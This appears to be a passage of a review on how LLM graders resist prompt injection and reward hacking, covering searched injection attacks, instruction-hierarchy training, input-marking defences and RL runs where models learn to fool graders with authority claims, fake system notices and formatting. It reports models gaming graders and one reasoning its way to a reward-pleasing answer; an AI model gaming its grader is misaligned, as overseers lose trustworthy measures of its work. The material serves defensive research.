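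InjecGuard, the retrained classifier, caught 77% of attacks, close to GPT-4o's 79%. It wrongly flagged 14% of ordinary texts, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, and both wrongly flagged about 13% of the texts in NotInject. InjecGuard took 15 milliseconds per text, while GPT-4o took nearly eight seconds. These results suggest that the two are about equally good at detecting easy attacks, but they don't establish which is harder to fool, because the attacks came from existing datasets and the false-alarm rates on ordinary text differed.

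*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) applied the same injection to label-only models and ordinary graders. The label-only models are called decision models, and the first well-known one was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A decision model receives a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. It differs from the small classifiers discussed so far because the operator still writes the question. In the notation above, it is P(v | I, x) with very few possible values of v.

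The models had to choose the better of two answers on two benchmarks, JudgeBench and LLMBar. Subramanian then added a note to the worse answer, addressed to the evaluator, and counted how many correct choices it reversed. The accuracy figures below combine the two benchmarks, weighted by number of pairs. The last column multiplies that accuracy by the share of correct choices that the note did not reverse, so it is approximate.

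| Model | Type | Correct without the note | Correct choices reversed | Correct with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 86% | 0.0% | 86% |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | Decision model | 84% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 85% | 23.3% | 65% |
| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 84% | 49.0% | 43% |
| Kev-4B | Decision model | 69% | 32.2% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Grader | 93% | 0.4% | 93% |
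| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | Grader | 86% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Grader | 72% | 2.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | Grader | 67% | 77.3% | 15% |

Limiting the output to a label did not make a model resistant. DReX-Max and Mercury-Decide were similarly accurate without the note, but with it one was unaffected and the other lost half of its correct choices. Of the 14 decision models in the study, five lost less than 5% of their correct choices and nine lost between 17% and 49%. Subramanian concludes that robustness depends on the individual model rather than the design, and the figures support this. The label-only design may still help small models, since the note reversed 32% of Kev-4B's correct choices, compared with 77% for Qwen3.5-4B, a grader of the same size.

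A label-only classifier cannot reason before it answers. When Qwen3.5-4B was allowed to reason first, it chose correctly on 84% of JudgeBench, compared with 67% for Kev-4B, but it took a median of 117 seconds per verdict, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev-4B. A reference answer can make up for much of the missing reasoning. With one written by GPT-5.6, Kev-4B reached 88%, and eleven of the decision models reached 90% or more. On long inputs, even the strongest decision models scored 10 to 12 points below GPT-5.6.

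These results all come from a single run with a note that Subramanian wrote and did not tune to each model. A determined attacker would do more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks adapted to each target defeated most of twelve published defences, including filters. The study followed each defence's original test, so it did not rank the defences against each other.

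Removing instruction-following therefore removes one kind of failure, but whether it reduces total error has to be measured. The likely gain depends on the grader the classifier would replace. In Subramanian's test, Claude Opus 5.5 makes almost no errors from obeying injected instructions, so a classifier would have to make very few errors to improve on it. Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning makes so many that a fairly poor classifier might do better.

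None of these studies settles whether a classifier that takes no instructions is harder to fool when used as a safety gate. Liu matched the false-alarm rates but used fixed attacks and weak graders. Subramanian tested current models, all with the same note, but a choice between two answers has no false-alarm rate, and the decision models read a written question. A direct test would set a small classifier and a capable grader to the same false-alarm rate on the same harmless texts, give an attacker the same number of attempts against each, and count how many bad texts eventually get through.

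## Whether graders withstand attacks that are searched for

The injections in the Wharton experiment and in Subramanian's comparison were fixed texts that nobody had tuned to a particular grader. An attacker can also use software to try many texts against one grader and keep the best. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured how well recent graders withstand such searched attacks. They wanted to test a simple defence, which was to put the graded text in the part of the prompt that models should trust least.

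### Five layouts under equal pressure

Seven models each graded responses on three tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the grader received a question, the correct reference answer and a response, and returned "correct" or "incorrect". On MT-Bench, it scored a response from 1 to 10. On Arena-Hard, it compared a response with one by OpenAI's o3-mini and chose the better one.

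The attacker had to use the same text for every question, so the text could not contain a real answer. An attack succeeded if the grader marked the text correct, gave it at least 5 out of 10, or preferred it to o3-mini's response. Gros and Gleave ran each task in five layouts:

- Single message: one user message contains the instructions, the question and the graded text.
- Split roles: the instructions are in the system message and everything else is in the user message.
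- Tool result: the instructions are in the system message, and the graded text arrives as the result of a tool call. The operator writes both the call and its result into the prompt, so no tool ever runs.
- Split roles with a warning: the system message adds that the graded text is untrusted and may try to manipulate the verdict.
- Tool result with a warning: similar warnings appear in the system message and in the tool's description.

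Gros and Gleave ran 18 automated searches of equal effort against each combination of model, task and layout, because an attack tuned to one layout could make the others look safer than they are. Each search repeatedly revised its attack. They then tried the best text from each search on 60 questions the search had not used. The table gives the average attack success rate for three of the seven graders.

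| Task | Grader | Single message | Split roles | Tool result | Split roles, warning | Tool result, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GSM8K | Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8b | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 16% | 15% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| MT-Bench | Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 80% | 82% | 89% | 91% |
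| MT-Bench | Qwen3-8b | 51% | 42% | 96% | 50% | 96% |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Arena-Hard | Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8b | 10% | 14% | 53% | 19% | 51% |

All seven graders were at least 99.5% accurate in every layout when Gros and Gleave gave them ordinary right answers and deliberately wrong ones, so poor grading does not explain the GSM8K results. Yet a model that answered every question with one of these attack texts would score 28% on average with GPT-5.4 as its grader and everything in a single message.

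The averages combine searches that found a very effective text with searches that found nothing. With GPT-5.4, the most successful quarter of searches found texts that worked on at least 43% of questions with a single message, and at least 97% with the tool result. An attacker who ran four independent searches would have a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of getting at least one result from the top quarter. With split roles and a warning, at least three quarters of the searches against GPT-5.4 found essentially nothing.

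Warnings didn't help every grader. Across all models and tasks, a warning clearly reduced the attack success rate in 7 of 42 comparisons and clearly raised it in 3. GPT-5.4 benefited greatly from a warning with split roles but not at all with a tool result, whereas Sonnet 4.6 benefited with both. In the exam-grading study by Li, Filippov and colleagues, a warning cut the success rate of hand-written instructions from about 60% to 23% against Qwen3-4B, but only from 100% to 95% against Llama-3.1-8B.

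### Why the least trusted channel did worst

OpenAI's published specification for its models gives tool messages "no authority" by default, so Gros and Gleave expected layouts with a tool result to be safer. They compared attack success rates with and without a tool result in 60 cases, counting a difference as clear if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The rate was clearly higher with the tool result in 29 cases, clearly lower in one, and not clearly different in 30. Chance alone would produce about three clear differences, in either direction, so it could explain the single decrease but not the 29 increases.

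The effect was strongest on GSM8K, where 17 of 21 comparisons got worse. By the published intervals, 7 of 21 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5 of 18 on MT-Bench also got worse. Qwen3-8b, the weakest grader, accounts for nine of the 29 comparisons that got worse.

Gros and Gleave inspected some of the successful GSM8K texts. Most stated the desired verdict and then claimed either that someone had already verified the answer or that the text had the authority to dictate the result. They suggest that models are more likely to accept such claims in a tool result because tools are usually right in training. Search results and program output are often a better source of facts about the world than the user is. On this account, a message's role has to indicate both where a text came from and how far to trust it, and the two can conflict.

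The explanation fits better if we separate obeying a text from believing it. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) gave ten open models identical malicious instructions in different places. Among the five models whose developers had trained them to work as agents, the instructions succeeded 53.3% of the time in a tool's description but only 6.7% of the time in its output. Those models discounted orders in tool output, but a model that does so may still believe a claim that someone has checked an answer, because the claim is not an order.

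*IH-Benchmark* (2026) draws a related distinction between content that a tool supplies for a task and authority that the operator delegates to that tool. If an operator tells an assistant to follow a permission checker's decisions, the assistant should follow the checker's output, but not a document that merely claims to contain such a decision. The graded text in Gros and Gleave's prompts was only content, but the graders may have treated it like a checker's output.

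Some evidence contradicts the idea that models trust tools. In *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026), three small open models sided with the user over sensor data at least 83% of the time on questions about physical activity and smart homes, but at most 15% of the time on health data. Models' trust in a data source seems to depend on the subject as well as the channel.

Ye and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They found that models identify a text's source mainly by its style, and they call this role confusion. To test whether style also decides if an attack succeeds, they took an attack that imitated a model's private reasoning and had another model reword it, keeping the argument but removing the style. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Stating plainly who had written a text also changed how the models represented it, much as a real role marker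 would.

If models mostly ignore the tool marker, though, wrapping the graded text should make no difference. Role confusion therefore explains why the defence gave no protection, but not why it did harm. The harm might come from trust in tools or from the order of the prompt. In the single-message GSM8K prompt, a sentence from the operator follows the graded text, whereas the graded text comes last in the simplified tool layout that Gros and Gleave print.

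The tool layout also changed some verdicts when there was no attack. Qwen3-8b preferred a weaker model's response to o3-mini's in 16% of Arena-Hard comparisons with split roles, and in 33% with a tool result. Some of its failures under attack may therefore come from the layout itself.

An operator can't predict a grader's resistance from the official ranking of roles, and even small changes to a prompt can greatly affect it. Al Masoud and colleagues report that in RobustJudge, a test of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 models, the choice of prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

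### What the instruction hierarchy asks of a grader

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, compared language models to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, whoever wrote it. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of access, and the paper proposed that models should likewise follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of privilege. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training recipe had since used more than three or four levels.

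Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a study from OpenAI, state the rule exactly. Let B be the set of replies that the higher-ranking messages allow, and C the set of replies that the next message asks for. The model should choose its reply from

B ∩ C if that set is not empty, and from B otherwise.

A lower-ranking instruction therefore counts only if it is compatible with everything above it. This works well when a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN, because a user's request for the PIN plainly conflicts with it. The rule is harder to apply to grading. Suppose the system message instructs the model to output "correct" or "incorrect", and the graded text contains an instruction to output "correct". If B contains both words, the injected instruction is compatible with B, and under a literal reading of the rule the model should obey it. If B contains only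 the accurate verdict, the injected instruction conflicts with B whenever the answer is wrong, but the model must grade the answer before it can detect the conflict.

The rule doesn't cover a claim that someone has already verified the answer, because such a claim contains no request. This may be why a written warning helped GPT-5.4 so much with split roles. The warning is an instruction to distrust both demands and claims, so the grader no longer has to detect a conflict.

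Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to check. They avoided tasks that need a language-model grader, since a model in training can learn to exploit one. Another model generated conflicting messages throughout the training. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, with gains on types of task absent from the training. The training had only small drawbacks. For example, GPT-5-Mini's win rate in chat comparisons against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%.

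Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. The attackers, who could refine their attempts, beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained model on 11.7%. When the retrained model also checked its own output, they beat it on 7.1%. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and 52 against the retrained one, so the improvement wasn't due to attackers giving up sooner. But when the researchers trained an attack model against the retrained model, the attack model's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

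None of these tests involved grading. In the nearest training task, the model had to find a particular item in a message, such as the last city mentioned, and return it in a fixed format. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) comes a little closer to grading. It creates conflicts between two instructions for processing text and runs a program for each to produce the right and wrong replies for training. A grader faces a similar choice when the operator asks it to assess a text and the text contains an instruction to do something else.

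Ye and colleagues doubt that current training teaches models to recognise where text comes from. They think models mostly learn what known attacks look like, which gives little protection against new ones. But the models in Guo and colleagues' study improved on unfamiliar tests, which suggests that they learned something more general. It is unclear how much of this training GPT-5.4 received, but its tool-result score shows that the hierarchy did not reliably protect it while grading.

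Ye and colleagues also found that the further into a prompt a passage appeared, the less the models represented it as a system message. Adding system markers later in the prompt didn't change this. So the end of a long rubric may carry less authority than its beginning, even if the operator puts all of it in the system message.

### Marking, separating and filtering untrusted text

Operators can also mark untrusted text without using roles. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, puts delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it. It requires no retraining, but it works only if the model treats the marked text as untrusted. Some operators repeat their instruction after the untrusted text. In Guo and colleagues' tests, this made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. Such additions helped the retrained model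 little and reduced its capability more, and some made it less robust.

Two methods train the model to respect a fixed boundary between the operator's prompt and the data. One, *StruQ* (2024), uses software to put them in separate parts of a structured query and trains the model to follow only the prompt. The paper reports that the method is secure against a wide class of hand-written injections, but claims only improved security against attacks found by optimisation.

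*SecAlign* (2024) instead trains a model on pairs of replies. In one example, the prompt asks for a Python function and the data describes a test for prime numbers, followed by an unrelated question about dinosaurs. The model learns to prefer the reply that writes the function over the one that answers the question. Simple string operations can create these examples from existing training data, so nobody has to label them. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success of both hand-written attacks and strong optimised ones to nearly zero. But the same paper then broke defences of this kind with attacks designed around the models' architecture.

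An injected question about dinosaurs is also much easier to separate from the task than a claim about the answer being graded. SecAlign reports a small test that put the data in a dummy tool's output, much as Gros and Gleave did. GPT-4o-mini followed a simple injection only 1% of the time. That test involved neither grading nor a searched attack, so it doesn't contradict the later result.

A stricter approach, CaMeL, works out an agent's plan from the trusted instructions before the agent handles any untrusted data. This can stop an injected email from changing which actions the agent takes, but it can't protect a grader's verdict in the same way, because the verdict has to depend on the untrusted text.

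The remaining option is to remove injections before grading. A filter that looks for words such as "ignore" fails if the attacker writes in another language, which the grader can often understand. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted text in eight languages into passages from a standard collection for testing search engines. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-32B, then judged how relevant each passage was to a query. A false pass here is a passage the grader rated more relevant than human assessors did.

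Injected instructions raised Qwen3-32B's false-pass rate from 26% to between 31% and 62%, with the highest rate in Russian. GPT-OSS-20B's rate rose from 22% to 69% in English and 38% in Russian, but was almost unchanged in Irish, at 21%, and fell to 18% in Swahili. Vo and colleagues say that injections raised the rate in every language, but the Irish and Swahili figures for GPT-OSS-20B do not quite support this. They also give baselines of 19% and 23% elsewhere in the paper, so the smaller changes are uncertain. Graders may be less vulnerable to instructions in languages they understand less well.

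PromptArmor, the prompted detector from the resume study, can also remove what it finds. It lowered the rates for instructions to between 19% and 30%, close to the baselines. It worked in all eight languages but sometimes removed legitimate content.

The team was most concerned about text that contains no instruction. Adding phrases from the search query raised the false-pass rate to 25–31% for GPT-OSS-20B and 30–38% for Qwen3-32B. PromptArmor usually didn't remove these phrases, because a passage about a topic naturally contains words from queries about it. A modified version removed most of them, but irrelevant text that resembled the passage still raised Qwen3-32B's rate to as much as 35%. An earlier study, *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), had found GPT-4o fairly resistant to inserted keywords and queries but vulnerable to inserted sentences. The larger model was not reliably safer in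 that study either.

These injections were fixed, and the study is preliminary and covers only two models. It is still relevant to searched attacks, because an attacker running a search can try other languages and texts without instructions as easily as new wordings.

### Verdict format, parser and reasoning

Gros and Gleave suspect that GSM8K was the easiest task to attack because the grader had only two verdicts to choose from. Arena-Hard had built-in protection because the attacker didn't know whether its text would appear as response A or B. A text that only demanded a win for one of them could succeed at most half the time. Qwen3-8b's 53% with a tool result exceeds that limit, so some texts won from both positions.

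The researchers then repeated the Arena-Hard searches on the two GPT models with the attacker's text always in position B, and told the attacker so. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 8% to 15% with a tool result and stayed at zero with split roles and a warning. GPT-5.4-mini's rate with split roles and a warning rose from 3% to 42%. An operator who always puts the text under test in the same position loses much of this protection.

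The three tasks differ in more than their verdict format, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results came from the format. On Arena-Hard, an empty claim had to beat a real response from o3-mini, while on GSM8K it only had to be graded "correct".

On MT-Bench, many apparent successes were parser errors. The standard parser takes the first score in single or double brackets, so if the grader quotes a demand for ten out of ten and then gives the response a 1, the parser records a 10. Gros and Gleave repeated the searches and the final tests with a parser that takes the last score.

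| Grader | First score, single message | Last score, single message | First score, tool result | Last score, tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1% | 82% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8b | 51% | 33% | 96% | 95% |

Sonnet 4.6 had appeared almost defenceless with a single message, but its verdict was nearly always correct. Reading the last score also revealed more of the harm from tool results. The attack success rate was clearly higher with a tool result in 11 of 18 comparisons, up from 5 with the standard parser.

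A parser can also miss successful attacks. Haiku 4.5 often added the word "rating" inside the brackets, and the standard parser could read only 32% to 72% of its scores for ordinary responses, depending on the layout. Gros and Gleave count an unreadable score as a failed attack, so they excluded Haiku 4.5 from the MT-Bench comparisons. Software that makes the grader put its verdict in a separate field, as in *Humanity's Last Exam*, should prevent both errors.

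The main experiment used each model's default settings, under which only the Qwen models reported any extended reasoning. Gros and Gleave reran the GSM8K attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium amount of reasoning. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 25% with a single message and from 97% to 27% with a tool result, so using a tool result raised the rate by only 2 percentage points instead of 26. With a warning added to the tool result, the rate fell from 94% to 8%.

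These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tuned the attacks to the model without reasoning and did not repeat the search with reasoning turned on. Reasoning also does not always protect a grader. Qwen3-8b reasoned by default and still accepted almost every GSM8K attack.

### Reconciling searched and fixed attacks

The Wharton injections raised frontier graders' scores by about 2.6 percentage points on average. On GSM8K, an attack text contains no answer and should never pass, so the success rate equals the average rise in score. GPT-5.4's 28% with a single message is therefore about ten times the Wharton figure, and the different measures can't explain the gap.

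*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a searched attack with fixed ones on the same graders. The searched attack worked best on every model except Llama-3.2-3B, where it succeeded 58.2% of the time and a fixed attack succeeded 60.1%. The strongest graders in that comparison, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now obsolete. Al Masoud and colleagues report that the defences of a commercial grading service from Alibaba stopped conventional attacks, but a searched attack combined with a long stretch of irrelevant text raised the service's average subscores from about 1.5 to more than 6.

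Searching does not always find a better attack, though, as with the refined instructions in the exam-grading study. An operator may make searching much harder by revealing little about each verdict.

The task and the parser explain much of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted more than 90% of the hand-written and refined instructions in the exam-grading study. Under Gros and Gleave's searched attacks, with a single message and no warning, the attack success rate against it was 58% on GSM8K, 2% on Arena-Hard, and 1% on MT-Bench when the parser read the last score. The rates against GPT-5.4 were 28%, 0% and 0%. On MT-Bench, whose ten-point scale most closely resembles essay grading, the strongest graders held up about as well against searched attacks as the Wharton graders did against fixed ones. This measure slightly favors the graders, because an attack that raised a score from 1 to 4 would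 count as unsuccessful.

The limited search is a more serious reason for caution. Gros and Gleave describe their attacks as far from optimal, and a more skilled attacker would probably do better in every layout, as Nasr and colleagues' attackers did against published filters. An attacker who could write a new text for each question could also attach it to a plausible but weak answer, which the experiment did not allow. Gros and Gleave draw conclusions only about which layouts are easier to attack, and the worst-case rate could be much higher than any they report.

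The results are most worrying for safety gates that strangers can query, because a gate usually returns pass or fail, and these attacks succeeded most often against that format. The lowest attack success rate on GSM8K was 2%, against GPT-5.4 with split roles and a warning. Any operator could write that prompt, but with the same warning, the rate against Sonnet 4.6 was still 36%. None of the three tasks was a safety decision, so the rate against a real gate could be higher or lower.

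## What changes when the graded model is trained against the grader

Gros and Gleave's searches changed only the attack text, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. If the grader sometimes rewards a worthless kind of answer, training makes the model write that kind more often, which earns more undeserved rewards and reinforces the pattern. This can happen even if the model has no information about the grader and no goal of deceiving it. The stock opening phrases that Zhao and colleagues noticed arose this way.

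### How verdicts become training

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. The grader gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

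Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If the grader passes all eight answers or none of them, the model learns nothing from that question. Otherwise, if the grader passes a share q of the eight answers, each passed answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

When rewards are normalized within a group of eight answers, a passing answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one to pass and about 0.5 if six pass. A false pass therefore influences training most on hard questions, where nearly every honest attempt fails.

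### Which weakness a model finds

A grader may accept many worthless patterns, but training can reward only the ones that the model actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict which pattern a model would exploit first. They define a pattern's exposure as

exposure = propensity × false-pass rate,

where propensity is the share of the model's answers that consist of the pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

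Suppose that a model writes 256 answers per step. In 2% of them it merely claims that an advanced method has confirmed the answer, and the grader accepts this authority claim 61% of the time. In another 0.5% it declares the answer correct and promises a proof that never comes, and the grader accepts this 90% of the time. The expected rewards per step are

authority claim: 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1
promised proof: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 ≈ 1.2.

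The promised proof fools the grader more easily, but the authority claim is likely to take over because it collects rewards more than twice as fast. In the main experiment, a pattern needed between 234 and 804 rewards to take over. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to those runs predicts that, if each were the only pattern, the authority claim would take over at about step 90 and the promised proof at about step 240. By step 240, the authority claim would probably have displaced the promised proof.

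These numbers are close to those of two runs in the study. The authority claim took hold first in both, at steps 50 and 60. In one run, the promised proof later overtook it. Once most answers in a group are authority claims, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, so a pattern that the grader accepts 90% of the time earns a positive advantage. In the other run, the model had stopped writing promised proofs by then, so training could not reinforce them. Exposure at the start predicts which pattern comes first, but not which one the model ends up with.

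### The evidence for exposure

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each run lasted 300 steps, and the grader's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked the answers exactly, but training did not use its results. The team studied 14 patterns, ranging from a lone bracket and random characters to false claims of correctness and orders to the grader.

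On its own, the model wrote these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a grader that accepted every one would have given fewer than 0.03 undeserved rewards per step. To make the patterns more common, the researchers fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by the 14 patterns. They varied how often each pattern appeared, independently of how easily it fooled the graders. In three control runs without planted patterns, the model did not exploit the graders.

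The model learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven graders. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-pass rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it had the highest value on neither measure.

These 12 runs began from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not independent tests. Ten further runs are more convincing because the researchers recorded their predictions before training. In six of them, the researchers planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and chose pairs for which exposure predicted a different winner from either false-pass rate or propensity. Exposure was correct in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one pattern outright, and exposure predicted the winner in three. When the rule blocked the pattern that had originally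 won, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later with a different pattern. Fixing one weakness may therefore help an operator very little.

A grader's false-pass rates alone still help predict which patterns are exploited. Lyu and colleagues also measured how often each measure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one, where 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-pass rate alone 0.937, and accuracy on ordinary answers only 0.379.

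A grader that is more accurate on ordinary answers can still be easier to exploit. A verifier fine-tuned from a small DeepSeek model was 97.9% accurate on the graded model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. But it accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. When the same three starting models were trained against each grader, all three learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and only one learned to exploit the original.

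### Why only hard problems

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred among the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. There were none in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of answers to the hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to the easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

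A pattern also has to do better than the answers around it. Its average advantage is positive only if

false-pass rate > average acceptance rate in the group.

In one of the runs with a blocked pattern, exposure pointed to a fake system notice that the grader accepted 30% of the time. The average acceptance rate was 26%, so the notice had almost no advantage and never took hold.

A good grader's rare mistakes matter most on difficult problems. A pattern that the grader wrongly passes 5% of the time has no advantage over real attempts on problems that the model solves a fifth of the time, but it does on problems that the model almost never solves. Developers often want to train on difficult problems because the model has little left to learn from easy ones.

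### How far the result carries

The experiment provides little evidence of how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training, because the researchers had to plant the patterns. Similar patterns could enter training without being planted, though, since developers often fine-tune on text from other models. Lyu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which exploits in about 1% of such data were enough for the behaviour to return during reinforcement learning. A larger model might also find patterns that nobody has listed, whose exposure an audit can't calculate.

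The graders were mostly small, with between half a billion and seven billion parameters. The largest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, dates from 2026 and still accepted a lone bracket on 85% of problems. But the team didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model, because it accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems. The predicted number of undeserved rewards with that grader was below 0.17 per step, and in the main runs the trained models had learned no pattern for which this number was below 1.9. A better grader can reward the known patterns too rarely for a model to learn them, but only measurement can show whether a particular grader does.

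### Exploits that nobody planted

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a model that unexpectedly learned to exploit GPT-4o as a grader. Su was training four models, each with four mixtures of rewards, for a different project. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B answered factual questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o compared its answers with the reference answers. After about 400 steps with nothing unusual, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose sharply, both on HotpotQA and on SimpleQA, a benchmark Su had kept out of training.

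On a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers correct, compared with 5.3% before training, but the model had not learned more facts. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before. (The training curves show a much higher peak, of about 95%, and Su doesn't explain the difference.) Grading the same answers five times gave almost the same result, so random variation in the verdicts doesn't explain the increase after training.

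The model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of "key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Nobody had to plant this pattern, probably because models already write this way fairly often, so training could reward it.

To test the layout's effect, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to other models' answers without changing their content. Those models' scores rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. Su writes that the exploiting model's scores barely moved, but they rose by 10 points on SimpleQA and fell by 4 on HotpotQA. A second test, with a newer model doing the reformatting, fits the claim better: the other models gained 12 to 17 points and the exploiting model lost 1 to 5. Some of the gains may have been genuine if the reformatting models added correct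 facts, and Su doesn't report checking for this.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asks for a single word, and has not seen the problem again. This is weak evidence for short prompts, since 15 of the 16 original runs had no problem either. The rise on SimpleQA is a clearer warning that new questions don't reveal an exploit if the same grader marks them.

### Restraining the training

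In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) produced a more severe failure and tested ways to prevent it. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with a variant of GRPO. They gave the grader, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the problem, the correct answer and the model's response, and it scored correctness from 1 to 5. In the smaller model's run, the grader's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to write unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags.

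The table shows true accuracy after training with either the grader or an exact check of the answer and its format as the reward.

| Training method | Grader, 0.5B model | Grader, 1.5B model | Exact check, 0.5B model | Exact check, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
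| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Unrestrained training against the grader almost eliminated the larger model's ability to solve these problems. The same training with an exact check nearly doubled its accuracy. The larger model's results come from single runs, but the gap is too wide to dismiss easily.

A KL penalty, the usual restraint, lowers the reward as the model's answers become less like those it gave before training. This limits exploits but also limits what the model can learn. Gradient regularisation instead penalises steepness. The gradient measures how quickly the expected reward changes as the model's parameters change, and training maximises

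expected reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where a slightly different answer would lose the reward, while good answers keep their reward when the wording changes a little. In the unrestrained runs, the gradient grew as the exploitation began, so it may also serve as a warning.

Gradient regularisation worked best in every column, but both models still did better with an exact check than with the grader. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could steer a model toward an error that isn't a sharp peak. GPT-4o's preference for headings may be such an error, since it raised the scores of many differently worded answers.

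### Swaying a grader and instructing it

None of these exploits was a prompt injection, because brackets, tags and headings aren't instructions to the grader. The graders misjudged the answers that contained them.

Some of the 14 patterns in the study by Lyu and colleagues gave the grader an order, and two of the runs with recorded predictions compared an order directly with a false claim. The order was a fake system notice demanding a pass, and the false claim was a promised proof. The model wrote the notice slightly more often, but the grader accepted it 30% of the time, compared with 90% for the promised proof, which prevailed in both runs. Training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, and for this grader an unsupported assertion worked much better than an order.

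The researchers had also supplied the instructions to the grader themselves. Models rarely address a grader when they answer a mathematics question, so the probability that a model would write such an instruction is normally close to zero, however well the instruction might work. A model that reasons about its grader, however, might write one deliberately rather than by chance.

### Models that learn to consider the grader

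*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examined this possibility. It defines a reward-seeking model as one that forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it. In one example, a user asked a model late in its training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

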